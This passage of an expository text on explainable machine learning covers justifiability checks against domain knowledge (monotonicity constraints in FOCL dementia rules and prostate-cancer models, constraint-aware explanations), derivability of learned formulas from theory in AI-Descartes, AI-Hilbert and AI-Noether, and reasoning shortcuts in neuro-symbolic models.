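| Measure | Clustering | Removal | Both |
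|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with full explanations | higher | no significant difference | higher |
| Answer time, compared with full explanations | no significant difference | no significant difference | shorter |
| Confidence, compared with full explanations | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering helps understanding and removal saves effort. The evidence for removal is indirect, because the small group that had only removal was not significantly faster, but the group that had both was faster than the group that had only clustering. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049).

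Clustering may have helped mainly because it taught participants more about the rule, rather than because it made explanations simpler. "Water or mud" is longer than "water", but it also tells the reader that mud would have worked, which the full explanation of a flower growing in water leaves out.

Removing a condition from an explanation is safe only for the cases that were considered. A redundant condition in a decision tree makes no difference to any possible input, but "spiky leaves" is irrelevant only if every flower has them. In a clinic where all the patients cough, removing the cough condition would shorten the triage rule to "refer if T or F", which would be wrong for a patient with a fever and no cough.

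## Checking learned rules against knowledge of the domain

An explanation can be faithful, provably sufficient and short, and still give a reason that no expert would accept. Justifiability is the degree to which a model or rule agrees with existing knowledge of the domain. In *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues treat it as a criterion alongside accuracy and comprehensibility, and propose a way to measure it. Any such measure requires domain knowledge in a form that a program can test, usually a list of constraints.

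### Directions, signs and impossible combinations

A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction in which a feature may affect the output. The model f is monotonically increasing in feature i if, for any two inputs x and x′ that differ only in that feature:

if x′ᵢ > xᵢ, then f(x′) ≥ f(x)

The same idea applies to the parts of a model, where domain knowledge can fix the sign of an input's effect. In a model that adds up points, a positive test must not have a negative weight. In a set of rules, a positive test may count towards a referral but not against one, so "refer if there is a fever and no positive test" would break the constraint. For models that output probabilities, *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich, 2012) turns such knowledge into constraints on probability distributions.

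Other constraints concern the inputs alone. "Men cannot be pregnant" rules out a combination of feature values, whatever the model would output for it.

Some constraints express norms instead of facts. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) uses monotonicity constraints to enforce principles such as "do not penalize good attributes".

Even simple constraints rule out many possible rules. Of the 256 possible triage rules, only 20 never cancel a referral because a patient also has a positive test, a fever or a cough. This constraint lowers the VC dimension, which measures how freely a set of rules can fit data, from 8 to 3. This is why Altendorf and colleagues recommend using such domain knowledge when training data is sparse.

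But those 20 rules include both the correct rule and the faulty triage model. Fever and cough are plausible signs of illness, so checking only the direction of each effect would not catch the model's mistake. Doctors would have to add a more specific constraint, such as "never refer a patient whose test is negative", which leaves six rules and excludes the model.

### Counting wrong answers as signs of health

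Doctors screen for early dementia with short lists of questions. A patient might hear a name and address, such as "John Brown, 42 Market Street, Chicago", and try to recall it a few minutes later. The doctor adds up the errors and compares the total with a threshold. Pazzani and colleagues suspected that some questions matter more than others. They took patients' age, sex, years of education and scores on each question from an Alzheimer's disease registry, and used a program called FOCL to learn rules that separate normal patients from mildly impaired ones.

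FOCL produces a decision list, a series of rules in which the first one that applies determines the classification. In one list, wrong answers counted as evidence that a patient was normal. The first rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street. The next rule did the same for patients who were over 86 and had needed more than two repetitions to recite the address correctly.

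Pazzani and colleagues trace such conditions to two causes. First, FOCL builds a rule by adding one condition at a time, and each condition leaves fewer patients to learn from. Towards the end of a rule, a few misdiagnosed patients, badly recorded scores or lucky guesses can make a useless condition look informative. Second, several conditions may be equally informative, and FOCL may then pick one that makes no medical sense over one that does. Pruning helps with the first problem. It reduced the average number of conditions in a list from 18.63 to 4.65, and the average number that pointed the wrong way from 12.13 to 2.13.

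The remedy was a small change to the program: the user declares that impairment becomes more likely with age and with each wrong answer, and less likely with education, and FOCL then ignores any condition that contradicts these constraints. Pazzani and colleagues compared FOCL with and without the constraints over 50 random splits of the data, each with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing. They also asked two neurologists to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each of 32 lists, half of them learned with the constraints.

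| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions per list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Violations per list | 2.13 | 0 |
| Willingness, neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Willingness, neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Removing the violations did not reduce accuracy. When Pazzani and colleagues reversed every constraint, so that greater age counted as evidence against dementia, for example, accuracy fell to 88.1%. The drop was significant, so the data support the medically expected directions. But it was small, and the reversed rules were still more accurate than C4.5, the standard tree learner, which scored 86.7%.

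Neurologist 1 had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim, so the ratings from neurologist 2, who had no connection with it, are better evidence. For both, willingness was more closely related to the number of violations (absolute correlations of 0.43 and 0.62) than to the number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02). Yet a rating of 2.38 out of 10 is still low. This may be because a list can satisfy the constraints and still contain rules that few neurologists would want to follow. For example, the last rule in one of the constrained lists satisfies the constraint on education but classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, even if they got every question wrong.

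In 2001, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle repeated the comparison in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* and added a second task, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

### Survival after prostate cancer

More data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 American prostate cancer patients to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. They asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. Based on the majority answers and further discussion, they chose nine features for which an increase should only ever lower the predicted chance of survival,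 including age, tumour stage and the level of PSA, a protein in the blood.

They then trained boosted trees with and without these constraints. Even with 68,345 training patients, the unconstrained model sometimes predicted better survival at a later tumour stage or a higher PSA level, including in ranges with plenty of data. Both versions had an AUC of 0.77, meaning that 77% of the time they ranked a random survivor above a random patient who had died. In repeated trials on smaller samples, the constraints improved performance with 100 or 200 training patients and made no visible difference with more. Reversing the constraints made the model significantly worse at every sample size.

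Vallon and colleagues looked for violations in partial dependence plots. To make each plot, they set a feature to the same value for every patient, averaged the model's predictions, and repeated this for each possible value. These averages can hide violations. For example, a model might refer patients who have either a positive test or a fever but not both. If half the patients have a fever, the average referral rate is 50% with or without a positive test. The plot is therefore flat, even though a positive test cancels the referral for every patient with a fever.

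Building a domain constraint into the model prevents violations, provided the method enforces it for every input. Goyal, Dumančić and Blockeel point out in *SaDe* that the common approach of penalising violations during training only reduces them on the training data. The constraint should apply to the model and not just its explanation, because a monotone surrogate of a model that isn't monotone would look more sensible than the model and would hide the violations a doctor needs to find.

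The study also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model. Six clinicians saw pairs of bar charts for 216 patients, one from each version of the model, showing the five features that SHAP ranked most important to the prediction. They preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time, no better than chance. They chose it more often when the two models' SHAP values differed more (p = 0.031), which Vallon and colleagues take as early evidence that clinicians can tell the models apart when the difference is large.

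The overall result is more discouraging, possibly because of the format. The neurologists saw whole rules, and a rule such as "normal if the patient does not know the date" is obviously wrong. A chart for one patient, however, doesn't show how the prediction would change if the tumour were at a later stage, so it can't show that the model breaks a monotonicity constraint.

### Leaving out impossible patients

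Domain knowledge can also change which explanations count as sufficient. An ordinary abductive explanation has to hold even for combinations of features that no patient has. If φ stands for the known constraints on the inputs, the requirement becomes:

for every input x that satisfies φ: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v)

The triage model does not refer the patient who has only a cough. An explanation based on the model alone needs two values, "no positive test and no fever". Given the constraint that a positive test occurs only with a fever, "no fever" is enough, because a patient without a fever cannot have a positive test and so meets neither of the model's conditions for a referral.

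| Patient | Explanation | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough only | abductive | {no T, no F} | {no F} |
| Cough only | contrastive | {T}, {F} | {F} |
| None of the three | abductive | {no T, no F}, {no T, no C} | {no F}, {no T, no C} |
| None of the three | contrastive | {T}, {F, C} | {T, F}, {F, C} |

Contrastive explanations, which list the features that would have to change, can get longer under the constraints. The patient with none of the three features would have got a referral with a positive test alone, but no patient has only that feature, so the fever has to change too. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that in general any abductive explanation contains one that is sufficient under the constraints, and any contrastive explanation under the constraints contains an ordinary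 one.

### Mining constraints from the data

Yu and colleagues obtain their constraints automatically from the dataset:

1. Delete the column that contains the outcome.
2. Choose one value of one feature, such as "married", and treat it as the class to predict.
3. Use a solver to list short if-then rules for that value that no row of the data contradicts, such as "if the person is a husband, then the person is married".
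4. Repeat this for the other values and features, blocking any rule that is logically equivalent to an earlier one.

They applied the method to 24 datasets, some in several versions, making 62 in all. These are the average sizes of the smallest explanations for boosted trees on four of them:

| Dataset | Abductive, before | Abductive, after | Contrastive, before | Contrastive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
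| Adult (income) | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

Without the constraints, changing a single feature was nearly always enough to flip a prediction, but many of those changes produced profiles unlike anyone's in the data.

The constraints also affect how often LIME, SHAP and Anchor fail when a solver checks whether their explanations are sufficient. The next table gives the share of correct explanations, averaged over the datasets, before and after Yu and colleagues excluded inputs that broke a mined rule. The neural networks were small and had simplified weights.

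| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchor | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Much of the earlier case against these tools therefore relied on counterexamples that may never occur. SHAP's scores probably overstate its performance, though, because Yu and colleagues counted every feature that SHAP identified as supporting the prediction, and a long list is more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct explanations from all three tools included unnecessary features.

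The mined rules are less reliable than the word "knowledge" suggests. The average rule was right more than 99% of the time on unseen data, but there were nearly 2,000 rules per dataset. If 2,000 rules are each wrong on about 1% of new cases, a new case violates 20 of them on average. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual cases, but those cases are real people whom the solver treats as impossible, so the proof doesn't cover them. A miner would also produce the rule that positive tests occur only with fever if the hospital's records happened to contain no exception.

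Yu and colleagues suggest testing the rules on further data and discarding the inaccurate ones. They also provide a way to identify the rules an explanation relies on, by removing each in turn and using the solver to check whether the explanation is still sufficient. The explanation for the patient with only a cough would then be "no fever, given that positive tests occur only with fever". A doctor who has seen a positive test without a fever would know to reject this explanation.

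### Sufficient for the wrong reason

Constraints can also make irrelevant features look like reasons. Suppose the hospital replaces the model with the correct rule, "refer if and only if T", and positive tests still occur only with fever. For a patient with none of the three features, "no positive test" explains why the rule doesn't refer them. But "no fever" is also sufficient, because it rules out a positive test, even though the rule doesn't use fever. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) calls such explanations superfluous.

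A single prediction can have a great many explanations. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a model outputs the value of its last feature, which is "yes" exactly when at least about half of the others are. If there are 11 features and all are "yes", one explanation names the feature the model uses, and 252 others each name five of the remaining ten.

Their remedy is to compare coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another sufficient explanation covers all the same inputs and more. Under the correct rule, "no positive test" covers four of the six possible kinds of patient, while "no fever" covers only two of those four, so they discard "no fever". Under the faulty triage model, "no positive test" isn't sufficient, so they keep "no fever".

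Checking that no explanation with better coverage exists takes more computation than checking sufficiency, because it belongs to a harder class of problem. Cooper and Amgoud offer a version that needs less computation because it considers only the cases in a sample, but its explanations can contradict one another. For example, one explanation might be that a mouse is a mammal because it gives milk, and another that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both reasons apply to a platypus, but the conflict goes undetected if the sample doesn't contain such an animal.

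### When the surprise is true

The main objection to checking rules against existing knowledge is that the knowledge may be wrong. The program's soybean rules performed better than the ones the plant pathologist wrote by hand, so agreement with the handwritten rules would have been a poor test of the program. A check that rejects every unexpected rule will also reject any that are correct.

The objection is weaker against constraints that express norms. If a lender decides that paying bills on time must never lower an applicant's score, evidence that paying on time predicts default doesn't refute that decision. For factual constraints, Pazzani and colleagues reply that they would tolerate violations that accuracy required, and that these might even lead to new insights by prompting research to explain them. Accuracy on their own data required none. But the version of FOCL they tested could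 not have tolerated a violation, because it rejected any condition that violated a constraint, however strong the evidence for it. They planned to soften the constraints so that the program would accept a violation when no acceptable condition was informative enough.

Other methods make surprises even harder to notice. In *Rule Learning with Monotonicity Constraints*, Kotlowski and Slowinski (2009) propose an algorithm that makes the data monotone before learning any rules, so someone who reads only the rules won't see what the original data contained. Constraints may also reduce accuracy. In *Adding monotonicity to learning algorithms may impair their accuracy*, Ben-David, Sterling and Tran (2009) compared methods on fifteen real datasets and found that those designed for ordered categories, such as poor, fair and good, had no meaningful advantage over those that ignore the order.

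It therefore makes sense to train the model both with and without the constraints and compare the two versions on new cases. The comparison should focus on patients for whom the two models make different predictions, because overall accuracy also includes those on whom they agree, which can hide the difference. If there are two possible outcomes, exactly one model is right about each disputed patient. Suppose the models disagree about 40 new patients. If the unconstrained model is right about 22 of them, that is little evidence in its favor, since guessing by coin flip would get at least 22 right about a third of the time. If it is right about 30, its violation of the constraints deserves investigation, because coin flips would get at least that many right only about once in a thousand tries.

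The investigation should begin with the records. Mistakes in scoring or diagnosis can recur in new data from the same source, and so can the effects of treatment. For example, a hospital might treat every patient with a fever immediately, so that few of them later need a specialist. A model trained on its records would learn that fever counts against a referral, and would keep predicting well at that hospital. But a doctor who took this to mean that fever is harmless, and stopped treating it early, would put patients at risk. Data from hospitals that treat fever differently would help separate the effect of the fever from that of the treatment. If fever still counted against a referral there, doctors would have good reason to doubt their expectation that it makes a referral more likely.

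## Deriving what was learned from a theory of the domain

A rule can satisfy every constraint that experts have written down without being supported by what they know. Suppose a small medical theory contains two statements: a patient with a positive test has the infection, and anyone with the infection needs a specialist. The rule "refer if the test is positive" follows from this theory. The rule "refer if the patient has a fever and a cough" doesn't follow from it, but doesn't contradict it, because the theory contains nothing about fever or cough.

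The strictest way to check a rule against a theory of the domain is to accept the rule only if the theory entails it. In the train puzzle, the background knowledge B entailed the example only when combined with the hypothesis H. Here B must entail H by itself, written B ⊨ H.

### Proving that something is a cup

If the theory already entails a rule, there may seem to be nothing left to learn. But nobody may have worked the rule out yet, or the theory may use terms that are hard to check. Explanation-based learning, which researchers developed in the 1980s, uses an example to extract a usable rule from a theory. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, describe the method in terms of four inputs:

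1. a goal concept, such as "cup"
2. a domain theory that defines the concept
3. one training example
4. an operationality criterion, which limits the terms that the learned rule may use, for example to features that are easy to see

A theory of cups might define them by what they are for:

```
cup(X)         :- liftable(X), stable(X), open_vessel(X).
liftable(X)    :- light(X), has_part(X, H), handle(H).
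stable(X)      :- has_part(X, B), bottom(B), flat(B).
open_vessel(X) :- has_part(X, C), hollow(C), points_up(C).
```

The training example is a particular cup, described by facts about its weight and parts but also its colour and owner. The program proves from the theory that this object is a cup, and that proof is the explanation. It then drops every fact the proof didn't use, such as the colour and owner, and replaces the object with a variable. The resulting rule is that anything is a cup if it is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow that points upwards.

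The proof rules out colour from one example, whereas a learner without a theory would have to see cups of several colours. The proof also solves the problem of the train "explained" by a full list of its features, because the rule includes only the features that the proof needs.

The operationality criterion determines how far the program unfolds the proof. "Liftable, stable and an open vessel" is an equally valid rule, but a robot with a camera can't see whether something is liftable. A person who could pick the object up might prefer that shorter rule.

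The learned rule can only be as good as the theory. This theory is incomplete because it requires a handle, so it can't prove that a paper cup is a cup. It is also wrong, because a small bucket meets all the conditions. A theory can also be correct and complete but too slow to use. The rules of chess determine the value of every position, but most of the proofs are far too long to find. Mitchell and colleagues discuss incomplete, inconsistent and intractable theories as open problems for the method. Some researchers later wrote programs that use examples to repair a faulty theory. This is called theory refinement, and the University of Texas at Austin Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Publications* page presents it as a product of the lab's earlier work on explanation-based learning.

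### The period of two orbiting bodies

Physics has theories precise enough for a computer to use in proofs, so recent work on derivability mostly concerns physical laws. A common test is Kepler's third law, which gives the time two bodies take to orbit each other.

Let the bodies have masses m₁ and m₂ and stay a distance d apart. Both move in circles around their common centre of mass, at distances d₁ and d₂ from it. Newtonian mechanics then gives the period p as follows:

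1. The distances add up to d, and the centre of mass satisfies m₁d₁ = m₂d₂. Therefore d₂ = m₁d / (m₁ + m₂).
2. Gravity pulls on the second body with a force Gm₁m₂/d².
3. Keeping that body in its circle at angular speed ω takes a force m₂d₂ω².
4. Setting the two forces equal and substituting for d₂ gives ω² = G(m₁ + m₂)/d³.
5. One orbit takes p = 2π/ω, so p = 2π√(d³ / (G(m₁ + m₂))).

Someone who has only studied planets might propose a simpler formula that leaves out the smaller mass, p = 2π√(d³ / (Gm₁)). The period it gives is too long by a factor of √(1 + m₂/m₁).

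| Pair | m₂/m₁ | Error from leaving out m₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and Earth | 0.000003 | 0.00015% |
| Sun and Jupiter | 0.00095 | 0.05% |
| Star and a companion a tenth as heavy | 0.1 | 4.9% |
| Two equal stars | 1 | 41% |

Tests on the planets of our solar system would rarely expose the mistake, since Jupiter is the heaviest of them, but comparing the formula with the theory does so immediately.

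### AI-Descartes: formulas from data, proofs from axioms

Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, automate this comparison. Their system works as follows:

1. The user supplies data, a set of axioms, the operations that a formula may use, and limits on its length and error.
2. Symbolic regression searches for formulas that fit the data, and returns several.
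3. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X tries to derive each formula from the axioms. If it succeeds, the system returns that formula.
4. If the prover instead finds values that satisfy the axioms but not the formula, the formula is not derivable. The system then measures how far it is from one that is.

Write f for the candidate and f_B for the formula that follows from the axioms. The distance to the theory is the largest relative error over a set of inputs S:

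β = max over x in S of |f(x) − f_B(x)| / |f_B(x)|

The axioms determine the values of f_B, so nobody has to write it down. S can contain just the data points or the whole range they span. The system also extends the range of one variable at a time by a factor of ten. If the distance grows, the formula handles that variable wrongly.

Cornelio and colleagues tested the system on the planets of our solar system, on a set that added planets of other stars (exoplanets), and on pairs of stars. These are five of the nine formulas they report, in scaled units:

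| Data | Formula for p | Largest error on the data | Distance to theory at the data points | Distance over the whole range | Variables handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | √(0.1319d³) | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | d |
| With exoplanets | √(0.1319d³/m₁) | 8.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | d |
| With exoplanets | √(m₁²m₂³/d + 0.1319d³/m₁) | 16.4% | 11.0% | over 55,000% | none |
| Pairs of stars | (√d³ + m₁³m₂/√d) / √(m₁ + m₂) | 0.3% | 0.3% | timeout | none |
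| Pairs of stars | √(d³ / (0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | d, m₁, m₂ |

The third formula shows why the whole range matters. It differs from the theory by at most 11% on the data points, but it is off by a factor of more than 550 for some combinations of masses and distances that lie between those points. For pairs of stars, an evaluator who chose by fit alone would have picked the wrong formula, because the one in the last row fits the data slightly worse than the one above it but is almost exactly Kepler's law.

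None of the formulas could be derived from the theory. Even the last could not, because the theory requires the coefficient of m₁ to be 1 and the search returned 0.9967. The first formula differs from the theory by 0.5%. Leaving out the planets' masses accounts for at most a tenth of that difference, so the rest must come from the fitted constant. When Cornelio and colleagues say they rediscovered the law, they therefore mean that they identified a close approximation by its distance to the theory, not that the system proved it.

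### Time dilation and gas on a surface

In a second test, the target was Einstein's formula for how much a moving clock slows down. The search didn't find it, but it did find the standard low-speed approximation, which is proportional to v², where v is the clock's speed. The prover verified that this approximation stays within 2% of the theory from 37 metres per second up to 100 million, about a third of the speed of light. The approximation fails at higher speeds, but the check shows users where they can rely on it, and that range extends far beyond the speeds in the data.

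The third test used Langmuir's equation for the amount of gas q that sticks to a surface at pressure p. The axioms describe a surface with S₀ sites, each holding at most one molecule. Molecules stick at a rate proportional to the pressure times the number of empty sites, and leave at a rate proportional to the number of full ones. When the two rates are equal, q = S₀Kp / (1 + Kp), where K is the ratio of the two rate constants.

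Fitted formulas contain numbers where the theory has symbols such as S₀ and K. Cornelio and colleagues therefore replaced each number with an unknown constant and used the prover to check whether the formula follows from the theory for some values of those constants. The formula containing 0.9967 would probably have passed this test.

For methane on the mineral mica, the prover derived p / (0.00927p + 0.0759), whose largest error on the data was 13%. Another formula, (p² + 2p − 1) / (0.00888p² + 0.118p), was within 5% of the data, but it gives an impossible negative amount of gas at any pressure below about 0.4 in the units of the data.

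The method worked less well for isobutane on silicalite, where the only formula that the prover derived was off by as much as 51%. The problem was the theory, since a model with two kinds of site suits this material better. Two other candidates had the two-site form, with largest errors of 10% and 14%, but the prover ran out of time on both.

### AI-Hilbert: data and axioms in one search

AI-Descartes uses the theory only after it has finished searching for formulas. In *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression Using a Computer Algebra System*, Fox, Tran and colleagues (2023) explain that theorem provers are too slow to run on every formula during the search. They instead checked three simple constraints, one of which was that no gas sticks to the surface at zero pressure. Only 2.2% of the formulas that one standard program produced for nitrogen on mica met that condition.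 Rejecting every formula that violated a constraint made the search worse, because it often has to go through bad formulas to reach a good one. Penalising violations worked better.

Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving scientific discovery by unifying data and background knowledge with AI Hilbert*, include the full theory in the search for a law. Their system writes each axiom and each candidate law as a polynomial that equals zero. To derive a law, it multiplies each axiom by some polynomial and adds up the results. Since every axiom equals zero, so does the sum, which is the law. The multipliers are the proof, which anyone can check by multiplying out and adding.

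The following multipliers work for Kepler's law. F_g is the gravitational force, F_c is the force that keeps the second body in its circular orbit, and the units of p are chosen so that the factor of 2π drops out.

| Axiom (equals zero) | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| F_g d² − Gm₁m₂ | −p² |
| F_c − m₂d₂ω² | p²d² |
| F_g − F_c | p²d² |
| ωp − 1 | m₂d₂d²(ωp + 1) |

Both forces and ω cancel in the sum, which leaves Gm₁m₂p² − m₂d₂d² = 0. Substituting m₁d / (m₁ + m₂) for d₂ turns this into p² = d³ / (G(m₁ + m₂)), which is Kepler's law.

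The system looks for a law q that makes the following total as small as possible:

Σ |q(xᵢ)| + λ · distance(q, B)

The first term measures how badly q fits the data points xᵢ. The second measures the part of q that no combination of the axioms can produce, and λ sets the weight of the theory relative to the data. If the theory is complete, the system needs no data. For example, it used only axioms to derive the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves.

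If the axioms contradict each other, every formula follows from them and has a distance of zero. The user therefore limits the number of axioms that a proof may use, and the data determine which ones the system keeps. Cory-Wright and colleagues gave the system the five correct axioms for Kepler's law and a false sixth, the exoplanet formula that leaves out the planet's mass. With a limit of five axioms and measurements of four pairs of stars, the system returned Kepler's law.

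They also added a false Newtonian axiom about light to the axioms for time dilation, and the system derived Einstein's formula in six seconds. The test was easier than it sounds because they had told the system to drop one of two particular axioms.

Another experiment measured how much data a theory can replace. Without any axioms, the system needed 71 data points from simulated, noise-free orbits to find Kepler's law, and 46 when only the centre-of-mass axiom was missing. With fewer points, it found formulas that fitted the data almost perfectly but were wrong.

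The method works only for theories expressible as polynomials, which excludes many that involve derivatives or integrals. It also needs a lot of memory. The gravitational-wave derivation ran on a machine with 640 gigabytes and spent four hours setting up the problem, though solving it took seven seconds.

### AI-Noether: finding the missing axiom

When a formula fits the data but doesn't follow from the theory, the theory rather than the formula may need to change. *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proposes axioms to add to the theory so that the formula can be derived. This inference, from a result to something that would account for it, is called abduction.

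In one example, the theory contains the axiom x² = ay², the data support the formula b²x² = az², and nobody can measure y. Multiplying the axiom by b² gives b²x² = ab²y². For this and the formula to both hold, their right-hand sides must be equal, so a(z − by)(z + by) = 0. This is true if a = 0, z = by or z = −by, and adding any one of these to the theory makes the formula follow. Algebra alone doesn't determine which one to add, but someone who knows that a is the mass of a pendulum can discard a = 0.

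AI-Noether does the same for larger systems in three steps:

1. **Encode.** Combine the known axioms and the unexplained formula into one system of equations.
2. **Decompose.** Split the solutions into parts that can't be split further, as xy = 0 splits into x = 0 and y = 0.
3. **Reason.** Take each equation that describes a part, add it to the known axioms, and test whether the formula now follows.

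Srivastava and colleagues removed the law of gravitation from the axioms for Kepler's law and gave the system Kepler's law instead. The solutions split into four parts. Three describe useless cases in which the forces and some of the masses or distances are zero. The fourth gives F_g d² = Gm₁m₂, the law of gravitation, which was the only axiom the system proposed. The remaining axioms helped a good deal, since they already included a gravitational force and the force needed for a circular orbit.

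The researchers repeated the test on nine physical systems, removing one axiom at a time, and nearly always recovered it within seconds. When they removed two or three at once from six of the systems, they succeeded in 37 of 100 attempts. Some successes were partial. With three of Kepler's axioms missing, the method returned a single equation, F_g p² = m₂d₂, which is enough to derive the law but merges three physical ideas into one. In another test it returned ωp = −1 alongside the correct ωp = 1, although a negative frequency makes no sense here.

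In all these tests, the researchers knew the missing axiom and could recognise it. A scientist with a real anomaly would have only a list of candidates and would need new measurements to choose among them. Srivastava and colleagues mention one such anomaly, the lithium problem in astrophysics, in which the accepted models of the Big Bang imply three times as much lithium as astronomers observe.

### When good science doesn't follow from the theory

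Kepler published his third law in 1619, almost seventy years before Newton published the theory that entails it. The law would have failed a requirement that laws follow from existing theory. King adds the example of Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, which came before quantum mechanics. Both formulas were valuable partly because nobody could yet derive them, which gave later theorists something to explain. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* notes more generally that new results sometimes overturn the concepts behind earlier theories.

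Derivability is too strong a condition for accepting a formula. King treats it as one of several signs of a law's depth. Others include the range of phenomena the law explains, the number of separate laws it unifies and the accuracy of its novel predictions. Kepler's law did well on some of these before anyone had proved it.

The requirement can also be applied only if someone has written the theory down as axioms. Cornelio and colleagues say that few such axioms exist in machine-readable form even for physics, and medicine is surely further behind. *AutoSR* (2026) describes a looser alternative, in which AI agents propose, test and criticise equations using general physical knowledge and domain theory, then report their reasoning. This applies more widely, but a reviewer's opinion that an equation is plausible lacks the guarantee of a proof. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation discovery,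 instead highlights the distance to derivability as a way to balance fit against theory. A distance seems more useful than a pass-or-fail verdict because it distinguishes a rounded constant from a formula that is wrong by a factor of 550.

What a failed derivation shows depends on how it failed. If the prover ran out of time, the failure shows nothing, and for the kind of logic that AI-Descartes uses, no program can decide every case, however long it runs. If the prover found a counterexample, the formula and the theory can't both be exactly right. The counterexample doesn't show which is wrong, but it does suggest what to measure next. For example, the periods given by the short formula for orbits and by Newton's theory differ by 0.05% for Jupiter and by 41% for two stars of equal mass, so a few observations of such stars would show which is wrong.

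A successful derivation also has limits because, as King points out, a proof can establish what follows from a model but not that the model describes the physical world. The short formula, for example, can be proved from a theory in which the heavier body never moves. The lighter one then circles at the full distance d, gravity has to supply a force of m₂dω², and p = 2π√(d³ / (Gm₁)) follows exactly. The correct formula can't be derived from that theory.

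## Checking that the symbols mean what they appear to mean

A proof depends on the form of its statements, not on what their symbols stand for. The rule "refer if the test is positive" follows from the small medical theory about infection. But if the hospital's "test positive" column records only that somebody ordered a test, the model is applying the rule "refer if somebody ordered a test". It may still predict well, because doctors mostly order the test for patients they suspect of having the infection. A doctor who reads "positive test" as the reason for a referral will then believe something false about the patient, even though the model is accurate and the stated rule is good medicine.

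With a table, an evaluator can ask the hospital how it filled in the column. The problem is harder to find when a neural network produces the symbols. In a neuro-symbolic model, a network turns raw input such as an image into symbols, and fixed logical rules turn the symbols into an answer. The designers write the rules and name the symbols, but they usually train the network only on the correct answers, called labels, because annotating every symbol is expensive. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of symbols that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true symbols.

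### Swapping 0 and 1

Suppose a network takes two images as input, each showing a 0 or a 1. The rule is exclusive-or (XOR), so the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Now suppose the network classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| Digits in the images | Symbols from the network | Label from the rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
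| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets every label in the table right using symbols that are all wrong. More training data of this kind would not correct the symbols, because the table already covers all possible inputs. In the second row, the model's explanation would be that the first digit is 1, the second is 0, and they differ. That explanation has perfect fidelity, because the model did apply the rule to those symbols, but it is wrong about both images.

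The mistake can do harm when someone reuses the symbols. In an example from the 2023 paper, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights makes the car stop at the right times, though the explanation for stopping includes a red light that isn't there. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians.

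### Counting the shortcuts

A shortcut exists whenever the rules can produce the right labels for the training cases from the wrong symbols. Write g for the true symbols of an input, α(g) for the symbols that the network assigns to it, and β for the rules. The number of shortcuts is the number of assignments α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

minus one for the correct assignment. This counts only networks that always give the same symbols for the same g.

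If the XOR network looks at both images at once, it can map each of the four pairs of digits to any of four pairs of symbols, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments. The labels are right only if equal pairs stay equal and unequal pairs stay unequal. That leaves two options for each pair, or 2⁴ = 16 assignments, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each image separately, the only shortcut is to swap the two symbols.

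Suppose a network extracts "fever" and "cough" from doctors' notes, and the rule is to refer patients who have both. One combination of symptoms leads to a referral and three do not. If the training data covers every combination, there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 ways to assign extracted symbols to the true symptoms that give the right decision for every patient. All but one of these are shortcuts, which make the right decisions with the wrong symbols, for example by swapping fever and cough. In general, each label multiplies the number of assignments by Mᴹ, where M is the number of combinations that produce it.

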